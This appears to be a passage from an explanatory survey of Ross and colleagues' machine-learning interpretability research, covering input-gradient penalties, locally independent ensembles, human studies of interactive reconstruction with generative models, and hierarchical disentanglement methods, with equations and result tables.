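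Ross and Doshi-Velez concluded in their 2018 paper that adversarial training is not associated with greater interpretability, but there is good evidence against this. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow image edges as closely as those of networks trained with the gradient penalty. The 2018 experiments used a simple form of adversarial training, with single-step attacks, which may explain the difference.

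In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate gradient explanations from 1 to 5. Explanations from ordinary networks scored 2.08 for giving enough information and 2.02 for trust, while those from adversarially trained networks scored 2.99 and 3.08. The adversarially trained networks' explanations also concentrated on fewer pixels and changed less when the team added noise to the image. However, they were less stable by another measure, which compares changes in the explanation with changes in the network's output. Blurring the network's internal features during training partly corrected this and raised the ratings to 3.33 and 3.14. These ratings measure whether people find an explanation satisfying, which is a weaker test than whether they can use it to predict what the network will do.

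A theoretical result helps to explain the link. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, studied a close relative of adversarial training in networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the network grow and the attacks shrink at suitable rates, training selects, from among the most accurate classifiers, one that minimizes

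$$\int \lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1\, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the data and $[f]$ measures the network's complexity. The first term is an average gradient penalty, so in this limit the two defences do much the same thing. A penalty on absolute values also tends to push small entries to exactly zero, which would explain why the explanations concentrate on few pixels. Deep networks may behave differently. In his thesis, Ross had tried an absolute-value penalty on a deeper network and found it more robust than the squared penalty against the fast gradient sign method, but its gradients were not significantly sparser.

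Researchers now use the link in practice. *Mind the Detail* (2025), a study of magnetic resonance imaging, adversarially fine-tuned part of a network that detects objects in scans in order to get meaningful gradients from it. But the link seems to depend partly on the data being images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that in other kinds of data, robust features need not match patterns that people can perceive, and adversarial training can make explanations less faithful. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) adds that explanations based on a network's attention weights behave fundamentally differently from those based on gradients. The conjecture has therefore held up fairly well for gradient explanations of image classifiers, but much less clearly elsewhere.

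### Training networks to follow different rules

A robust network can still follow the wrong rule. Ross's earlier find-another-explanation procedure looks for alternative rules one at a time, but it fails if the first network already uses every feature and leaves none for the next. In *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification* (2018), a workshop paper, Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez showed that this is a common outcome. They built a dataset with eight features and four rules, each of which used two features and was enough to give the right answer. Logistic regression, a simple model that people often consider interpretable, learned a blend of the rules. It was 99% accurate in training but 49% to 75% accurate on tests where only one of the rules held.

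*Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (Ross, Pan and colleagues, 2019), presented at AAAI in 2020, developed the workshop paper's remedy into a way to train ensembles, groups of models that make predictions together. An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. Most methods encourage this by making the members disagree on the training examples, which reduces accuracy. Local independence training lets them agree on those examples and pushes them to differ in how their predictions change as inputs move away from the data.

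Two models $f$ and $g$ are locally independent at $x$ if the small step that increases $g$ the most leaves $f$ unchanged. For a very small step, that direction is the gradient of $g$, so the change in $f$ is

$$f\big(x + \epsilon\nabla g(x)\big) - f(x) \approx \epsilon\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla g(x)$$

This is zero when the two gradients are at right angles. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them, so a model cannot lower the penalty just by shrinking its gradient. Squaring the cosine penalizes gradients that point in opposite directions as much as those that point the same way. The full loss for models $f_1, \dots, f_M$ is

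$$\sum_m \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_m(x)\big] + \lambda\sum_{a \ne b}\mathbb{E}\big[\cos^2(\nabla f_a(x), \nabla f_b(x))\big], \qquad \cos^2(u,v) = \frac{(u\cdot v)^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. The penalty also has a statistical meaning. If small random noise is added to $x$, the cosine is the correlation between the resulting changes in the two models' outputs.

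For linear models, the gradients are the weights. If one model has weights $(1,0)$, and so uses only the first feature, and another has weights $(1,1)$, and so uses both, their dot product is 1 and their squared lengths are 1 and 2, so the penalty is $1/2$. If the second model has weights $(0,1)$, the dot product and the penalty are both 0. On a toy dataset where the two features always had the same sign, ordinary training learned a blend of both, while local independence training produced one network for each feature.

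### Tests on data far from the training examples

To test extrapolation, Ross and colleagues trained on the half of each dataset nearest the centre and tested on examples from the outer half. They compared their method with random restarts, which train the same network several times from different starting points, and with four other ensemble methods. The scores are AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

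| Dataset | Random restarts | Best of the other four | Local independence training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ionosphere | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Sonar | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| SPECTF | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Electricity | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The method was clearly better on two datasets and made little difference on the other three. When the team split the data at random instead, the method did about as well as the alternatives. The extrapolation results may be somewhat optimistic, because the team used validation examples from the outer half to choose the penalty strength and the number of models. A developer who does not know what shift to expect would not have such examples.

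### Intensive-care mortality

In the medical test, networks used laboratory results, vital signs and basic demographics from MIMIC-III, a public database, to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. With only 1,000 training cases, local independence training scored an AUC of 0.711, compared with 0.684 for random restarts and 0.697 for the best competing method. On the full data, which the paper says covers over a million patient visits, it scored 0.750, the same as random restarts, and tuning always selected the weakest penalty available. Ross and colleagues suggest that small datasets can be fitted by more rules, and that ordinary networks tend to learn similar ones.

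They also showed the networks' input gradients to two intensive-care clinicians. Ordinary networks associated high blood urea nitrogen with a higher risk of death, as expected, but associated high creatinine with a somewhat lower risk. This confused the clinicians, because high levels of either can indicate kidney failure. When the team trained two locally independent networks, one associated high creatinine with higher risk, and the two networks more or less divided the other main features between them.

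The two measurements carry much of the same information, so a network that uses both can give one a misleading sign and still predict well. A clinician who read only the ordinary network's gradients might have concluded that high creatinine was protective. The pair of networks revealed the overlap without anyone having to suspect it beforehand, although this evidence comes from conversations with two people, not a controlled study.

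### Limits of gradient-based diversity

Local independence does not make a rule correct. If one network relies on the tanks and another on the weather, their gradients may be at right angles, but someone still has to decide which network to trust. Data with $D$ features can also support at most $D$ fully independent models. On the intensive-care data, two highly independent networks did about as well as 13 weakly independent ones, so the number of distinct rules in the data can't be inferred from the best number of models.

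The penalty also depends on the units of measurement. Models with weights $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have a penalty of 0. If the first feature is recorded in units ten times larger, the same models have weights $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, and the penalty is 0.96. Putting all the features on a common scale first avoids this. The method worked with ReLU and its smooth variant softplus but was inconsistent with sigmoid and tanh, which flatten at extreme values. Training took about 1.5 times as long as with random restarts.

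Images cause a more serious problem. Real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and this part is often called the data manifold. Gradients can differ in directions in which real images don't vary. In the workshop paper, Ross and colleagues found that networks could satisfy the penalty by making their gradients perpendicular, without learning meaningfully different rules. The networks could do this by assigning enormous gradients to pixels that never change, or by splitting alternate pixels between them.

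One solution is to compare gradients only along directions in which the data vary. Another is to compress the images into a learned representation and apply the penalty there. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez tried the second approach on dSprites, a collection of simple shapes, with training labels that matched the shape's size, horizontal position and vertical position equally well. Three networks separated the two positions almost perfectly but were less successful with size, which the representation had mixed with position.

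## Measuring whether people understand what a model has learned, 2021

In two papers from 2021, Ross and his co-authors moved from studying input features to studying learned representations. In one, they introduced a test of whether people can understand the numbers that make up a representation. In experiments with nearly 200 online participants, some representations were much easier to use than others. In the other paper, they proposed a way to learn representations in which some numbers apply only to some examples. This method works well on synthetic data.

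### From pixels to concepts

Input gradients help an expert only if the individual inputs are meaningful, and single pixels have little meaning. In his master's thesis, Ross tried applying his penalties to more meaningful features. He made images of white squares in which small squares always had dark backgrounds and large squares had light ones, so either size or background was enough to predict the label. An ordinary network learned a mixture of both, scoring about 75% on each of two test sets in which only one of the properties still predicted the label.

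Ross then compressed the images into a representation that stored size and background colour separately. He trained two networks on it, with a penalty for relying on the same numbers in it. Each network was almost perfect on one test set and no better than chance on the other, so one had learned size and the other background. But he had used the true sizes and colours to train the representation. In most data nobody knows the underlying factors, so a model has to find them by itself and someone has to check whether people can understand the result.

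The usual tool for finding them is an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an input $x$ into a representation $z$, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of $x$ from $z$. The decoder is a generative model, a function $g$ that turns a representation into an image, a time series or some other instance. A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds a penalty that keeps the representations close to a simple distribution, which many researchers believe makes them easier to interpret.

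A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers corresponds to one of the factors that produced the data. In a disentangled representation of simple shapes, changing one number might alter only the size, while in an entangled one it might alter size, position and outline together. Researchers have several measures of disentanglement, but these require knowing the true factors, which usually means using synthetic data.

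### The interactive reconstruction task

Ross, Chen and colleagues knew of no work that had compared these measures with human understanding, so in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) they designed a task to test people directly. The user sees a target image, a second image, and an unlabelled slider for each number in the representation. Moving a slider immediately changes the second image. The user tries to make it match the target, guided by a percentage showing how closely the two images agree.

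In mathematical terms, the software draws two representations $z$ and $z'$ from the data, and the user changes $z$ until

$$d\big(g(z),\, g(z')\big) \le \epsilon$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two images and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance that counts as a match. For black-and-white shapes, the agreement is the share of pixels white in either image that are white in both. Two 10-by-10 squares that are one pixel out of line share 90 of 110 white pixels, an agreement of 82%. This would not be enough, because the synthetic datasets required 90%. Handwritten digits required only 75%. Users could skip a target after trying for 30 seconds, or 45 for digits.

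The software recorded the slider movements almost continuously. The team used these records to calculate the completion rate (the share of targets a user matched), the time taken, the distance the sliders moved and the accumulated error. Users also rated the difficulty from 1 to 7. The team expected people to be faster and more reliable when they understood the sliders, and to learn what the sliders meant by using them.

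For comparison, the team built a single-dimension task that resembles earlier tests of interpretability. The user sees one image and must say whether a hidden number is low, medium or high, with the help of other images in which that number varies. One version groups these images into low, medium and high examples, and the other shows them in rows in which the number gradually increases. Users learn whether they were right only after answering.

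### Results on data with known factors

The team used two synthetic datasets, each with five true factors. In dSprites, these are shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. Sinelines, which the team created, consists of time series that add a straight line to a wave:

$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3 \sin(z_4 t + z_5)$$

They compared an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE and a ground-truth model built so that its five numbers were the true factors. They recruited 90 paid online participants, 15 for each combination of dataset and task, and each participant worked with all three models. The table shows the results for interactive reconstruction, along with a standard disentanglement score from 0 to 1.

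| Dataset | Model | Disentanglement | Completion rate | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.15 | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.51 | 6.2 |
| dSprites | Ground truth | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.34 | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.63 | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | Ground truth | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.0 |

The autoencoder and the ground-truth model differed significantly in completion on both datasets, even after the team corrected for running 435 statistical tests. The VAE fell between them, but its differences from the other two were less certain.

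Three graduate students also tried the tasks while thinking aloud. One identified all five sliders of the ground-truth model for dSprites on the first question. With the VAE, the same student noticed that two sliders each moved the shape diagonally, which suggests that the model had partly mixed horizontal and vertical position.

None of the measures in the single-dimension task showed a significant difference between the models. On Sinelines, participants who saw grouped examples were right more often with the autoencoder (81%) than with the ground-truth model (65%), the opposite of what the team expected. Comments from the students help explain this result. They matched images by eye without working out what the hidden number did, and some ground-truth factors are hard to judge this way. For example, a wave looks almost the same at the lowest and highest values of its phase, because it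 has shifted by a full cycle.

### Results on handwritten digits

The true factors behind the MNIST digits are unknown, so the team compared models that researchers already believed to be more or less interpretable. They recruited another 105 participants and gave each one model. When the representation had five numbers, the average completion rates were 0.38 for the autoencoder, 0.40 for the VAE, 0.51 for InfoGAN and 0.62 for the β-TCVAE. InfoGAN and the β-TCVAE are designed to disentangle representations, and the β-TCVAE does so by training the numbers to be statistically independent.

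The best result, about 0.73, came from a semi-supervised β-TCVAE, which the team trained with digit labels to separate a digit's identity from its style. Participants rated its difficulty 3.4 on average, compared with 5.6 for the autoencoder. After a strict correction for multiple tests, the difference in accumulated error was significant, but the difference in completion was not (p = 0.0006, against a threshold of 0.00011).

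Ten students also used three of the models while thinking aloud. On average, only 20% of them could label any given autoencoder slider, but every student could label at least one slider of both the β-TCVAE and the semi-supervised model. They often independently chose similar labels for the semi-supervised model. The five students who used five-number representations rated their agreement that they understood many of the dimensions at an average of 3.6 out of 5 for the semi-supervised model and 1.4 for the autoencoder.

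The semi-supervised model had an obvious advantage, though, because its users could choose the digit with a button. All ten students commented on this. The model worked well partly because its makers had already given it the concept that people cared about most. The β-TCVAE is a better test of whether a model can learn understandable concepts without being given them. Its improvement over the autoencoder was sizeable, but with 15 people per model it was far from significant by the team's strict standard.

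### Understanding or blind search

A user can also solve the task without understanding the model, by moving one slider at a time and watching the percentage. Students described doing this with the autoencoder. The completion rate might therefore measure how easy a model is to search by trial and error. The β-TCVAE rebuilt digits less accurately than the autoencoder, with an error of 25.4 compared with 15.5, which suggests that it could produce a narrower range of images. Users might have found the target more often because they had fewer images to search through.

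Ross and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the results, but reply that users did better with the semi-supervised model even though it had a lower error than the β-TCVAE (20.8), and so a larger space to search. On Sinelines, the ground-truth model could reproduce every example exactly and still had the highest completion rate. Users also improved most consistently from earlier to later questions with the ground-truth and semi-supervised models, as they would if they were learning what the controls did.

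The Sinelines result is good evidence that a smaller space doesn't explain everything. The comparison on digits is weaker, because the digit button also shortens a blind search. A disentangled model may also be easier to search blindly because, if each slider controls one factor, a user can set it once and leave it. The best evidence of understanding is therefore what the students said and did. With the semi-supervised model, they could often tell which slider to move and in which direction. But only 13 people took part in these sessions, all recruited through computer science mailing lists.

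The team also excluded participants from the digit study who matched none of the seven targets. This left 88% of those who used the semi-supervised model with ten numbers, but only 42% of those who used the autoencoder with ten. Including the excluded participants would lower the autoencoder's completion rate from 0.35 to about 0.15 and the semi-supervised model's from 0.71 to about 0.62. The exclusions therefore made the gap between the models look smaller than it was, although some of the excluded participants may not have been trying.

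### How many sliders people can use

Ross and colleagues expected the task to become overwhelming with many tens or hundreds of sliders. A later study, *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022), suggests that the limit is much lower. Its 138 participants used between one and ten sliders to reconstruct computer-generated images of faces. Dang and colleagues removed the live score because it had let users in the earlier study ignore what the sliders meant. Participants took an estimated 19% more actions for each extra slider, and they also became less accurate and found individual sliders harder to interpret.

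Dang and colleagues concluded that five to ten sliders can be challenging, and recommended showing at most three to five in products for the public. Adding preview images to the sliders reduced the number of actions people took but did not make them significantly faster or more accurate. The study compared interfaces for a single model, so it did not test whether the task ranks models correctly. People might be able to handle more sliders if the sliders were more interpretable.

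The task also needs a measure of similarity that matches human judgement. Eight of the ten students in the digit study said the percentage did not always do so. For patient records, someone would first have to decide how to display a record and when two records count as similar. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024) includes the task among its methods, but the results it reports come from the original shapes, waves and digits.

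Other researchers have studied the link between disentanglement and interpretability without human users. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) examines five recommendation models on four datasets and measures interpretability with feature attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. This method is easier to repeat on many models than a user study, but it does not measure whether a person would understand them.

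### Numbers that apply only to some examples

An interface can show fewer sliders by displaying only those that matter for the current example. In *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2021) developed representations that make this possible. Their motivating example is diabetes, which has several types and subtypes. Some differences between patients probably exist only within one subtype, so a number that describes such a difference has no meaning for patients outside it.

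They created a dataset called Spaceshapes to illustrate the idea. Every image contains a moon, a star or a ship at some horizontal and vertical position. Moons also have a phase, stars have a sharpness and ships have an angle. Some ships also have a jet, which has its own length. In a nested representation, choosing "moon" would bring up the slider for phase and hide the ones for angle and jet length. A flat representation shows every slider all the time.

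Nested representations can also be more compact. Suppose that seven-eighths of the examples in a dataset need one number and the rest need eight, with 32 bits for each number. A flat representation uses $8 \times 32 = 256$ bits for every example. A nested one needs an average of

$$\tfrac{7}{8}(1 \times 32) + \tfrac{1}{8}(8 \times 32) + 1 = 61 \text{ bits}$$

where the final bit records which kind of example it is.

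### How MIMOSA and COFHAE work

Ross and Doshi-Velez split the problem between two algorithms. MIMOSA finds the nested structure, and COFHAE trains an autoencoder to follow it.

MIMOSA is easiest to follow on Chopsticks, their family of synthetic line graphs. In one of the simplest versions, each "stick" is a horizontal line at a random height, and a coin flip decides whether it is "chopped", meaning that its right half is shifted up or down. One number is enough to describe a whole stick, but a chopped stick takes two because its halves are at different heights. If each stick is plotted as a point, with the height of its left half on one axis and that of its right half on the other, the whole sticks lie along a diagonal line and the chopped sticks fill the area around it.

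The algorithm first compresses the data with an ordinary autoencoder. For each point, it looks at the nearest neighbours and works out in how many directions they vary, which is one along the line and two in the surrounding area. It then groups neighbouring points whose directions are similar. If the rows of $U$ and $V$ are the main directions at two points, the similarity is

$$\big|\det(UV^\top)\big|$$

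which is 1 when the directions span the same line or plane and 0 when the two are perpendicular. On Chopsticks, the threshold for grouping was 0.99, which for two lines means an angle of about 8 degrees or less. MIMOSA then joins similar groups over longer distances and discards small leftovers. Finally, it checks which groups lie inside others. Here the line lies inside the area, so MIMOSA infers that all sticks share one number and that a second applies only to chopped sticks.

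COFHAE trains a new autoencoder with this structure. Its encoder sets a number to zero wherever the structure makes it inactive. The training loss is

$$L = L_x + \lambda_1 L_a + \lambda_2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1-D(z)}{D(z)}\right]$$

The term $L_x$ measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the input, and $L_a$ measures how far the encoder departs from MIMOSA's grouping. The last term encourages the active numbers to be independent of one another. To calculate it, COFHAE shuffles each number among the examples in which it is active, and a second network estimates the probability $D(z)$ that a representation has been shuffled. If the numbers are independent, shuffling makes no detectable difference, so $D(z)$ is 0.5 and the term is zero.

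### Results against flat representations

To score a representation, Ross and Doshi-Velez checked whether each true factor $V_i$ matched some learned number $Z_j$:

$$R^4 = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_i \max_j \sqrt{R^2(V_i \to Z_j)\; R^2(Z_j \to V_i)}$$

Each $R^2$ measures how accurately one quantity predicts the other, with negative values set to zero. Both directions are necessary. If a learned number is the square of a factor that runs from −1 to 1, the factor predicts the number perfectly, but the factor's sign cannot be recovered from the number. The main experiments used a version of the score that compares numbers only where they are active.

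On these datasets, only the two new scores were consistently near-perfect for a model whose encoder had been trained on the true factors. Existing measures sometimes scored it lower. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) reports the opposite fault, that common measures can give entangled representations high scores.

The experiments covered Spaceshapes and eight versions of Chopsticks. MIMOSA found the correct structure on eight of the nine datasets. On the ninth, one of the most complex versions of Chopsticks, it generally recovered 12 of the 14 parts of the structure but discarded a quarter of the training examples. COFHAE had the highest average score on all nine datasets and was almost perfect on all but Spaceshapes and the two most complex versions of Chopsticks.

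The six flat methods generally produced more entangled representations than COFHAE, though three of them came close in some cases. Ross and Doshi-Velez gave two of these three the true structure of the categories, an advantage COFHAE did not have. The flat methods also often got worse as the penalty for dependence between numbers increased. This makes sense for nested data, where the numbers are not independent overall. An image with a jet length must contain a ship, for example, so it cannot also have a moon phase. In a separate test on one version of Chopsticks, an ordinary independence penalty did not help, even when the autoencoder had the correct structure. Applying the penalty only to active numbers brought the score close to that of a model trained on the true factors.

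These results depend on benchmarks that Ross and Doshi-Velez designed to have a clear nested structure. The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022) recommends considering hierarchical methods when the data have such a structure, but real data may not meet the methods' other assumptions. COFHAE assumes that the active numbers are independent within each category, whereas age and blood pressure are likely to be related within a subtype of diabetes. In preliminary tests, adding noise to the data led MIMOSA to mistake groups that needed one number for groups that needed two or three, which would be a problem for medical measurements. Ross and Doshi-Velez did not test nested representations on people, so it is unknown whether sliders that appear and disappear are easier to understand than a fixed set.
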